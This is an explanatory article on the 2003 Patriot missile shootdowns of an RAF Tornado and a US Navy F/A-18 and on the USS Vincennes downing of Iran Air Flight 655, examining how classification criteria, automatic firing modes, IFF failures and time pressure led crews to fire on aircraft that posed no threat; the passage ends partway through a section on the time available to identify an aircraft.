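# The 2003 Patriot Shootdowns and Iran Air Flight 655: Automated Air Defences Outside the Conditions They Were Built For

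## The three shootdowns and the idea of an operating envelope

An automated air defence system links radar, computers and guided missiles to automate much of the work between detecting an object in the sky and shooting it down. The US Army has used one such system, Patriot, since the 1980s. It is mounted on vehicles, so it can be set up wherever troops or cities need protection. The US Navy has another, Aegis, on its large warships. In 1988 and 2003, crews using these systems shot down three aircraft that were no threat to them, killing 293 people. One was an airliner. The other two belonged to the crews' own side, so their shootdowns are called fratricide, the military term for killing one's own or allied forces by mistake.

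At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the US-led invasion of Iraq, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning from a mission and had just begun descending towards Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, was coming straight at them. The crew fired in self-defence. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

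On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was near Karbala, in central Iraq, flying one of two F/A-18 Hornets back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Operators at two Patriot batteries and at the command centre directing them mistook his aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile. The centre ordered two launches, and White died. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives this account from a summary by US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. His aircraft had been mislabelled a "tactical ballistic missile". The US Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes these as missiles whose rocket burns only in the first part of the flight and which then follow an unpowered path to the target.

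Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, left for Dubai on the morning of 3 July 1988 from Bandar Abbas, where Iran's air force and its airlines shared the airport. Nearby, the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Sailors in the ship's combat information center, where its crew gathered sensor data and directed its weapons, mistook the airliner for an F-14, a fighter that the United States had supplied to Iran before the 1979 revolution. Seven minutes after take-off, two SM-2 missiles from the Vincennes struck the Airbus at 13,500 feet, about eight nautical miles from the ship, and killed everyone aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, put the number aboard at some 290, from six nations.

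Such mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two of the US Navy's own jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and shot one down, according to Task & Purpose's report on the Navy's investigation. The two men aboard ejected.

### From radar echo to missile

An air defence engagement begins when the radar detects an object by sending out pulses and receiving an echo. A computer then joins successive echoes into a track, a continuing record of one object's position, speed, height and label. Aboard the Vincennes, Flight 655 became track number 4131.

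The next two decisions, classification and identification, are easy to confuse. Classification is deciding what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification is deciding whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Speed and flight path are good evidence of what an object is, but much weaker evidence of whose it is. The main electronic aid to identification is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio question to which an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Modes 1, 2 and 4 are military, and Mode 4 is encrypted. Mode 3 is shared with civil aviation.

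Official documents use "classification" and "identification" loosely. In the Ministry of Defence summary, the Tornado was "wrongly identified" as a missile, which is strictly an error of classification. The two decisions can also affect each other. Patriot's computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the features for recognising a hostile missile, so a silent transponder could affect the decision about what an object was as well as whose it was.

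After that, the system or its crew ranks the tracks by the danger they pose and checks the most dangerous against the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and at what a force may fire. The last step is to assign a missile and launch it, or to recommend that someone else do so. Patriot and Aegis divided this work between computer and crew differently.

| Step | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis aboard the Vincennes in 1988 |
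|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Computer | Computer |
| Classify | Computer, from flight path and other features | People, from the data on their consoles |
| Identify | Equipment puts the IFF question; crew adds outside information | Equipment collects IFF replies; people interpret them |
| Judge the threat | Crew applies the rules of engagement to what the computer shows | Captain and his air-warfare officers |
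| Fire | Crew must approve, or in automatic mode must intervene to prevent it | Captain turns a key |

A Patriot battery, or fire unit, consists of one radar, a control station, launchers and supporting vehicles. *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a typical battery six to eight launchers and about 90 soldiers. The radar searches, tracks and supports the engagement, jobs that other air defence systems split among several radars. Only the control station is staffed. Its tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, an assistant launches the missiles, and a third soldier handles communications with headquarters and the other batteries. A separate command vehicle can coordinate several batteries, and in White's case such a centre gave the order.

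Patriot began as a weapon against aircraft. The Army activated the first battalion in 1982, and from 1988 new software also allowed it to engage tactical ballistic missiles. After a further upgrade, crews first used Patriot in combat in 1991, when they fired at Iraqi Scuds. By 2003 some batteries also had the PAC-3, a new interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it directly.

How much a Patriot crew decides depends on which of two modes the system is in, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The CSIS page says that the final launch decision requires a human, which is true only in semi-automatic mode. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of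 the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode. The need to engage ballistic missiles changed that, because each engagement is too fast and complex for a person to handle every step.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol in the 2003 war as "largely automatic" and said operators were trained to trust the software. The degree of automation differed between the two shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide before launching. In White's case, according to Hawley, the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so bringing a launcher to readiness was enough to start an engagement.

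Aegis automated less of the judgement. Its radar could follow many objects at long range, and its computers passed the tracks to other ships and displayed them on large shared screens. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Fogarty report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. On the Vincennes, sailors made that judgement. One labelled the track from Bandar Abbas "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. Another read a military IFF code on his equipment and reported a possible F-14, and a third attached the F-14 tag on the large screen. Captain William Rogers, the ship's commander, got the task force commander's agreement before he fired. The missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order before he pressed the button that authorised launch. Meanwhile,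 one of the ship's close-in guns, a last defence against missiles, was set to automatic with a hold on its fire.

Automation contributed indirectly to the shootdown of Flight 655. It affected what the ship's crew could see and how quickly they could shoot, but it did not choose the target.

### The operating envelope

An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds and heights within which it flies safely. Similarly, a weapon's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it has been shown to perform acceptably. These conditions are the targets it faces, the other traffic in the sky, the place, the equipment that has to be working, the time available and the crew. Conditions that nobody has tested lie outside the envelope, even though the weapon may well work in them.

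Patriot's record in 2003 shows why an assessment of the system has to consider what it was used against and what else was in the air. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, and none of the nine missiles did any damage. Hawley counts the two fratricides alongside these nine, which makes two wrong targets in eleven engagements, an alarming result for a system that had performed well against missiles.

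A weapon's stated mission does not settle this. The US Army's 1997 manual gave Patriot the task of protecting troops and other assets from all types of airborne threat, at very low to high altitudes. In the 2003 war its task was much narrower. Patriot was there to stop tactical ballistic missiles and could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. Both fatal errors therefore involved aircraft that the batteries were not there to shoot at. Neither version of the task specifies how many friendly aircraft may be nearby, or what a crew should conclude when one fails to answer an IFF question.

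An assumed condition is something designers or operators took to be true of the setting, whether or not they wrote it down. For example, Fogarty wrote in his report that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed primarily for the open ocean. There, an unknown aircraft usually has to fly a long way before it can do harm, so a ship has time to identify it. In the Persian Gulf, commercial air routes covered at least half of the navigable water, and the Vincennes first detected Flight 655 when it was 47 nautical miles away.

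Conditions can fail in three ways, and the remedies differ.

US ships in the Gulf had written standing orders to stay out of Iranian territorial waters. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, relates that the Vincennes entered them in pursuit of the gunboats after its helicopter reported coming under fire. The admiral who gave permission to shoot at the boats did not know where the ship was. The order was presumably meant to prevent clashes with Iran and had little to do with Aegis, but it limited where the ship could go, and following it would have kept the ship further from the coast. More written rules would not have helped here, because there was no effective means of enforcing this one.

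Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, performed very poorly in the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board said this was no great surprise, because many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and it was puzzled that there had never been enough support for a lasting fix. Although the weakness was known, the self-defence rules in force on 22 March still allowed a crew to fire at a track that gave no reply.

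Procedures existed for a Tornado whose IFF had failed, but the crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure. Investigators established only after the accident that some losses of power to the IFF might produce no warning in the cockpit. They thought such a loss was the most likely reason ZG710's IFF did not respond. Nobody can write a rule for a fault they haven't foreseen, but testing may find it, and a weapon with some margin for error may tolerate it.

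The boundaries are not always clear. One engineer may have reported a problem years before another failed to foresee it, and where to draw them depends largely on which documents survive and who is allowed to read them.

### What the public can check

Flight 655 is the best documented of the three. The Vincennes recorded data from its radar and its command and weapons computers on magnetic tape. Analysts at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, used the tapes to reconstruct the aircraft's path second by second, along with many of the operators' button presses. The head of the laboratory's Aegis office called the data as good as any his analysts had worked with. The tapes contradicted the first official account. Crowe had told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information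 on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

Even so, analysts could not recover what the captain and his two senior officers had called up on their own displays. Fogarty had no flight recorder and no wreckage, which only Iran could have provided. The public version of his report leaves out names, intelligence and nearly all the rules of engagement. According to Cox, the first release also withheld the fact that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

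The main public source on the Tornado shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's six-page summary of the RAF inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witnesses from both countries. The summary lists contributory factors and describes the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile as very broad, but gives no thresholds. Central Command published its own finding in a news release, from which the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and that investigators found no negligence.

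The evidence on White's death is the thinnest. Central Command said within weeks that it believed a Patriot had brought him down, as CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported, but it took more than twenty months to release a summary, which did not explain how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. In the summary's account, Patriot misread a real aircraft. Hawley's explanation is that radar interference produced a track where there was no missile, and the interceptor then homed in on the Hornet. The full Defense Science Board report, which might help to decide between these accounts, remains classified, and even according to the published summary, the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes.

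## How Patriot classified friendly aircraft as missiles

Patriot's computer infers what an object is mostly from how its position, measured by radar, changes. It calculates speed and heading from two positions a known time apart, and the angle of descent from the height lost over each kilometre of ground. It then compares these figures with the flight paths its programmers expect of each kind of threat, and shows the crew the result as a symbol on a screen. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the same calculations are used to distinguish one type of missile from another and to predict where a missile will land.

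A Patriot crew has only part of an object's flight to judge by, and much of what the computer shows them depends on how it has already classified the object. Over a whole flight, a ballistic missile looks nothing like a jet. Tony Mason, a retired air vice-marshal who advised a British parliamentary inquiry into the Tornado's loss, said in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that he could hardly imagine a system confusing the two.

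The predicted impact point is an example. Once a ballistic missile's motor has burned out, only gravity and air resistance act on it, so a short stretch of its path is enough to calculate the rest, forward to the impact and back to the launch. Crews in 2003 relied on these predictions. A Central Command spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that they let six Iraqi missiles pass because of where the missiles would land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

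The same arithmetic also produces launch and impact points for an aircraft, but they are meaningless. Ignoring air resistance, an unpowered object moving level at 250 metres per second, nine kilometres up, would fall for about 43 seconds and land nearly 11 kilometres ahead. A computer that mistook a jet at that speed and height for a ballistic missile would predict an impact there and put the launch point the same distance behind. A battery 11 kilometres ahead of the jet would appear to be the target. The Army has not published the rules that Patriot's software used, which were surely more elaborate than this. Still, launch and impact points calculated for a misclassified aircraft result from the misclassification, so they are not independent evidence that the object is a missile.

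Anti-radiation missiles are easier to confuse with aircraft. Aircraft usually launch them, so they start at the altitudes where aircraft fly and then descend towards a radar. A jet descending to an airfield with a Patriot battery in front of it follows a similar path for a while. The jet's speed might distinguish it from a missile, but only if Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles exclude that speed.

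### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning to Kuwait with a larger group of coalition aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence, its crew had completed their checks and were following the published speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles and working largely alone, because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

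As the pilot began his descent, the Tornado's flight path matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol for one appeared on the Patriot crew's screen. The battery sent an IFF query, but the Tornado's IFF was faulty and did not respond. The track now met all the criteria. With about a minute to decide, the crew launched a PAC-2, an older interceptor designed to explode near its target. It hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after the descent began.

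The RAF's board of inquiry listed the classification criteria first among eight contributory factors. The criteria were so broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. A 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database supports the board's view, noting that Iraq's air force never joined the fighting and that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons.

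Some of that is hindsight, since nobody could be certain on the third day of the war that Iraqi aircraft would stay on the ground. But the board's argument depends on what was known about Iraq's weapons before the war. A flight path that only another country's missile could have produced was poor evidence of an Iraqi attack.

The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An anti-radiation missile has to keep heading for the radar until it hits, whereas an aircraft on its way to land will eventually level off or turn, and each new radar measurement makes the missile explanation less likely. The symbol on the screen was therefore provisional, but the crew treated it as final. The summary does not state how long they would have had to wait. The crew also couldn't know how much of their minute they could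 safely wait, because a real missile would have been getting closer.

American investigators found that Patriot misidentified the Tornado because the aircraft's IFF had failed, according to the American Forces Press Service. The RAF board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. But the American finding does not explain why the lack of a reply should have counted as evidence of a missile. Neither missiles nor friendly aircraft with broken transponders answer IFF queries, so the strength of that evidence depends on how common each of them is. That night there were many friendly aircraft over Kuwait and no Iraqi anti-radiation missiles.

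### Between the two losses

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before a battery fired, according to Hawley. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but kept the batteries in automatic mode. The computer could still classify a track as a ballistic missile and select it for engagement, but no interceptor would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

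This made a person part of the firing sequence again but left the classification criteria unchanged. It also meant that whenever a missile track was already on the screen, an ordinary preparatory step became the decision to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have kept preparation separate from the decision to fire, but it would have slowed the response to real missiles.

On 24 March a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to the jet. The Associated Press reported the next day that, according to Central Command, the pilot used an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter travelling with the battery, told CBS News that everything went white and that the people around him thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

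In this incident, the pilot mistook an American radar for an Iraqi one. Philip Coyle, who had run the Pentagon's weapons testing in the 1990s, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile battery's radar was on him but may not have known it was a Patriot. The article described the radar lock as preparation for firing, while Central Command's statement mentioned only the lock. Neither account explains why the battery locked on or how its screen labelled the F-16, so the incident cannot simply be counted as a third case of Patriot mistaking an aircraft for a missile.

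Patriots locked on to other allied aircraft too. The historian Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, wrote that "more than a few" allied crews had to manoeuvre hard, release chaff (strips that confuse radar) and call control aircraft to break a Patriot's lock. Central Command called the Tornado and F-16 incidents "separate and distinct" but said it was considering changes to procedures, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. The causes may well have differed, but the danger to pilots was the same, because they could not tell from the cockpit whether a battery had classified them as an aircraft or a missile.

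### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant White and his lead pilot were near the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach to Baghdad, returning from a bombing mission. According to Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004), intelligence officers had told the Patriot battalion in the area to expect heavy attacks there with chemical warheads. Riggs had left the battalion's Echo Battery before that night and relied on unnamed sources for what followed. His account is the most detailed, and it agrees in outline with Central Command's summary, which The Washington Post reported.

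One battery's equipment showed White's jet as an Iraqi missile, and its crew notified the battalion's command centre. The centre also marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, picked up the jet, and its crew decided that the supposed missile was aimed at them and the unit they were defending. Riggs' sources said this was Echo Battery and that its screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery.

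With each report, operators became "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same hostile missile, according to Central Command. But the batteries used the same type of radar and presumably similar software, so an error in one could also occur in another, which made their agreement weaker evidence than it looked. Checking the object's speed would have provided stronger evidence. Echo's operators could press a tab to see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

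An officer at the command centre had ordered Echo to ready its launchers. In Hawley's account, the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, wanted only to prepare. He either did not know or forgot in the moment that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Two PAC-3s launched. White radioed that he could see missiles and that they were tracking him. When he turned, the missiles followed. After hearing from Navy officials, his father, Dennis White, told CBS News that the encounter was over within about four seconds.

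According to Central Command's summary, the centre ordered the launches, but Hawley and Riggs both describe an order to raise the launchers' status. Hawley's account deserves weight because he led the Army's later study of human performance in these incidents, and his team read the boards' reports. The summary may be a shortened description of the same event.

Investigators also disagreed about blame. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news story on the summary, soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the summary did not specify which procedures. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias. Central Command decided against disciplining anyone.

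A second shootdown nearly followed. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the lead F/A-18 on Alpha Battery's screen changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. Riggs' sources said that Alpha had orders to launch. Its officers had more time because they were further back, so they looked more closely at the flight data and held their fire. The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, but its crew no longer trusted the display and held fire too.

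Alpha's restraint is good evidence that a crew could detect the error from the data, at least for the lead jet. It also shows a weakness in the standby order, under which the only human decision was to ready the launcher. That decision came when the crew knew least, because readying a launcher takes time and an officer who fears that a missile will arrive within seconds has good reason to do it before anyone has checked the speed.

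### False missile tracks

Patriot crews had been seeing false missile tracks since before the invasion. At Camp Virginia in Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers follow what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. More often, the screens showed missiles where there was no object. Commanders told him they had seen nothing like it before Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

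Army documents confirm that the problem was widespread. CBS News quoted an Army report on "spurious TBMs" (tactical ballistic missiles) at various Patriot sites in the theatre. Soldiers at those sites did not tell one another about the anomalies, according to the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper by air defence staff. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait did not hear about them.

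A false track can mean either of two faults. The computer may be following a real aircraft but misclassifying it, and better classification criteria would help with that. Or the radar may be reporting a position where there is no object. Better criteria are of limited use against this second fault, because the computer is correctly describing the motion in the radar data, but the data are wrong.

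Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a critic of Patriot since the 1991 war, proposed a cause in 2004. A radar finds an object's distance by timing an echo. It multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, because the pulse has travelled out and back. Suppose two similar Patriot radars, in the same operating mode, illuminate the same aircraft. Some of the second radar's pulse bounces off the aircraft to the first radar. If this reflection arrives a tenth of a millisecond after the first radar's own echo, the computer may read it as another object in the same direction but 15 kilometres further away. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* calls this false object a ghost target.

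A ghost moves differently from the real aircraft. Suppose a jet is flying away from the first radar at a constant height of 10 kilometres. When the jet's straight-line distance from the radar is 15 kilometres, the ghost appears 30 kilometres away and 20 kilometres high. When the jet is 20 kilometres away, the ghost appears 35 kilometres away and 17.5 kilometres high. The ghost has therefore fallen 2.5 kilometres and travelled about a third farther than the jet in the same time. The difference in speed is larger when the jet passes nearly overhead. Postol argued that, for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and descent would closely match those of a short-range missile such as Iraq's al-Samoud.

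The mechanism works only if the delay between the two pulses stays nearly constant or changes in a suitable way. A drift of one microsecond per second would alter the ghost's apparent speed along the line of sight by 150 metres per second. Radars that kept different rhythms would produce ghosts that jumped about, which a computer should reject. Postol worked from geometry and battery positions that he estimated from an Army briefing slide. He had no recordings of the signals and called his explanation a guess.

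This was more likely in 2003 because the Army had placed many batteries close together, and aircraft at greater heights come within view of more radars. John Pike, the director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, said in MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned for so many batteries to operate so near one another. If Postol was right, the trouble came from assuming that neighbouring batteries' radars were harmless to each other.

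His theory isn't needed to explain the Tornado's classification. The RAF board, which had the aircraft's data recorder, found that the jet's real flight path met Patriot's criteria for a missile when the jet began to descend. Riggs' sources called the Tornado's symbol a cruise missile, but the board's finding is better supported.

The explanation that fits the Tornado does not fit White's F/A-18, which was not descending to land. He and his leader had climbed after their mission and were heading home. The radar interference that Hawley blamed in 2017 is close to Postol's idea, although Hawley did not say that another Patriot caused it. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote simply that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Both statements could be true if interference distorted the track of the real aircraft.

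Some details suggest that the track was not purely a ghost. Two batteries and the command centre believed they were tracking the same missile. A ghost appears beyond the aircraft along one radar's line of sight, so a second radar would normally show any ghost in a different place. Riggs' sources also described two symbols for the two jets, one marking a missile and the other an unknown object. A ghost should have appeared in addition to White's jet, making three symbols. The sources also said the track did not resemble the false ones crews had seen before. This evidence is not decisive, because the sources were anonymous and Pike thought the radars were reporting separate tracks and confusing the computer that had to combine them.

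Postol also told MIT Technology Review that two of the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the friendly aircraft, and so had locked on to objects far from the expected path. He saw this as a fault in the interceptors' homing. The corrections are consistent with a ghost target, since the real aircraft would have been kilometres from the predicted position, but also with a real jet misclassified as a missile. An object in free fall drops almost two kilometres in 20 seconds, while a jet in level flight stays at the same altitude, so an interceptor sent towards a predicted ballistic path would have to correct its course to hit the jet.

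The official summaries do not settle whether the batteries were tracking White's jet or an echo of it. Recordings might have, but none of the electronic data recorders in Echo's battalion were working, according to Riggs. The Defense Science Board's published summary did not list radar interference among the shortfalls. In December 2004, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reported that new software would improve the "identification, classification and correlation" of airborne objects. Correlation means deciding which tracks from different sensors belong to the same object. The Army evidently saw room for improvement there, but it did not connect the change to White's death. White's father, Dennis, kept a copy of the accident report on his own web page, according to a reader of Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

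### What wider criteria cost

Any rule for recognising missiles can miss a missile or mistake an aircraft for one. If the limits on speed, height and descent are wide, the system will miss few missiles but misclassify more aircraft. Narrowing the limits reduces the number of aircraft misclassified but makes the system more likely to miss a missile that flies in an unexpected way.

Bertuccelli (2004) compared the two possible errors in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student study at MIT. Failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly military aircraft would kill fewer than ten. A simple calculation shows how strongly this difference favours firing. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a missile, *M* the deaths if a missile gets through, and *F* the deaths if the crew shoot down a friendly aircraft. The expected deaths are *pM*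 from holding fire and (1 − *p*)*F* from firing, so firing is the less deadly choice whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 1,000 and *F* is 2, that threshold is about 0.2 percent, so it would make sense to fire even at a track that was almost certainly a friendly jet.

Bertuccelli found it puzzling that crews left Patriot in automatic mode when they knew about the false tracks, and he suggested that part of the reason might be that a missile hit could kill far more people than a mistaken shot. That difference explains a good deal when the threat is a chemical warhead falling on a crowded camp, but much less about the Tornado, which Patriot mistook for an anti-radiation missile. Such a missile would have been aimed at the battery's radar, which has nobody inside it. If a hit killed ten people and a mistaken shot killed two, the probability of a real missile needed to justify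 firing would rise to about 17 percent. Losing the radar would also leave the troops behind it unprotected, which lowers that figure, but only if ballistic missiles arrive before the radar is replaced. The case for very broad classification criteria was therefore much weaker for anti-radiation missiles than for ballistic ones.

Even a rare classification error could matter, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. If one sortie in about 4,500 had produced a convincing missile track, there would have been as many false missiles as real ones engaged. A test with a few dozen aircraft could easily miss an error rate that low.

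Patriot's criteria also did not guarantee that crews would engage everything Iraq fired. The Army's history of the war does not fully explain why crews did not target several other Iraqi missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Predicted impact areas explain some of these cases. Without an explanation for the rest, nobody outside the Army can work out how many missiles narrower criteria would have let through, or how much safety was gained by putting aircrews at risk.

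Reducing both errors at once requires more information, such as local intelligence. Criteria fitted to Iraq's weapons would have excluded flight paths that only other countries' missiles could produce, but might have missed a weapon that Iraq had acquired in secret. Someone would also have had to refit them for each new war. Soldiers in 2003 were poorly placed to do this because, according to the U.S. Army paper, there was minimal general knowledge of the data loaded into Patriot at start-up and its effect on the air battle.

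Waiting can also give a crew more information, as the Tornado's likely reclassification and Alpha Battery's restraint both suggest, but crews had little time to wait. A briefing slide that Postol reproduced put an al-Samoud's flight at three to four minutes from launch to impact, with only 30 to 45 seconds of warning at the end. Bertuccelli estimated that a crew took 10 to 60 seconds to check a target and another 20 to select a launcher and load the data. For a short-range missile, the crew could use up the whole warning before they finished checking, and a rule that they must always wait would have meant letting some missiles land.

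Tests against real targets would show how far the criteria could be tightened before they excluded real missiles. In 2017 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, was still asking the Army for a Patriot flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, to check the models and simulations it relied on.

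## Aegis close to a coast and a civilian airport

The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute at most to question what their screens showed. The US Navy built Aegis to give its crews more time. It developed the system during the Cold War to protect aircraft carriers in open water, where it expected Soviet aircraft, ships and submarines to launch many missiles at once. A ship facing such a raid has to track dozens of objects and shoot at them quickly, so it needs to detect them while they are still far away.

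In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report, Admiral Crowe wrote that the purpose of the long-range radar was to give operators more time to react, gather data and make considered judgements. He wrote that these advantages "can be severely eroded" close to a land-based airfield, and he blamed geography rather than the system.

The Navy trained its crews for large raids, routinely simulating attacks by 30 or 40 aircraft. Captain George Gee, who directed its surface combat systems division, told a Senate hearing after the shootdown that the crew of a ship like the Vincennes could sort out 50 to 100 aircraft at a time. Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its written case to the International Court of Justice, quotes him to argue that a single airliner should have been easy to handle.

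The difficulty was identifying aircraft, not the number of them. In May 1988, on the way to the Gulf, the crew practised off the Philippines against 17 attacking aircraft, with other traffic nearby. According to the US Department of Defense, they distinguished friendly aircraft from attackers mainly by encrypted Mode 4 replies. In the Gulf they had to distinguish Iranian attackers from airliners, and neither could reply in Mode 4.

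Crowe defended the decision to send an Aegis cruiser to such a narrow sea. Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles on the coast that it could launch at a few minutes' notice and that would reach a ship within seconds. No other American ship was better at stopping them. Stopping them required Aegis's speed, but the job also put the Vincennes within a few minutes' flight of an airport, where the crew needed time to recognise an airliner.

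### 3 July 1988, minute by minute

Early that morning the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery reported Iranian gunboats, eventually thirteen of them, near merchant ships by the Strait of Hormuz. The Vincennes went north to investigate and sent its helicopter to watch the boats. At 06:15 GMT the helicopter's crew reported that the boats had fired at them, having seen flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away.

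Rogers took both ships towards the boats at high speed. When he asked for permission to fire, the task force commander told him to check that the boats were not leaving, and Rogers replied that they were coming closer. The Vincennes opened fire at 06:43, four minutes before Flight 655 took off, and stopped at 07:03.

The table shows the airliner's altitude and its distance from the Vincennes. Most of the figures come from the ship's tapes, as the US Department of Defense published them.

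| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | Height (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner over the runway |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | A supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | First radio warning, on a military channel |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a possible F-14; a gun jams |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests an airliner |
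| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | Rogers holds fire; warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The frigate USS Sides gives the last warning on the civil channel |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 | About 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | First missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | First missile hits |

The gun battle and the air warning were both at their most confusing around 06:50. A shell jammed in the forward gun, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its aft gun to bear. The ship heeled, and books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles in the combat information center. At about the same time, an operator picked up a stray military IFF reply and reported a possible F-14.

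One officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

Rogers had told the task force commander that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance he waited, because the ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, he heard reports that the aircraft was descending, though it was still climbing.

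Aegis did not rush the crew into firing. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence pressed the wrong buttons several times, and the missile supervisor asked more than twenty times for a radar to guide the missiles before the system assigned one. The coordinator pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. At 07:19 the crew of the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14.

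### The time budget

The time a ship's crew has to identify an approaching aircraft is (*D* − *d*)/*v*, where *D* is the range at which the radar first detects the aircraft, *d* is the range by which the captain must decide, and *v* is the aircraft's closing speed.

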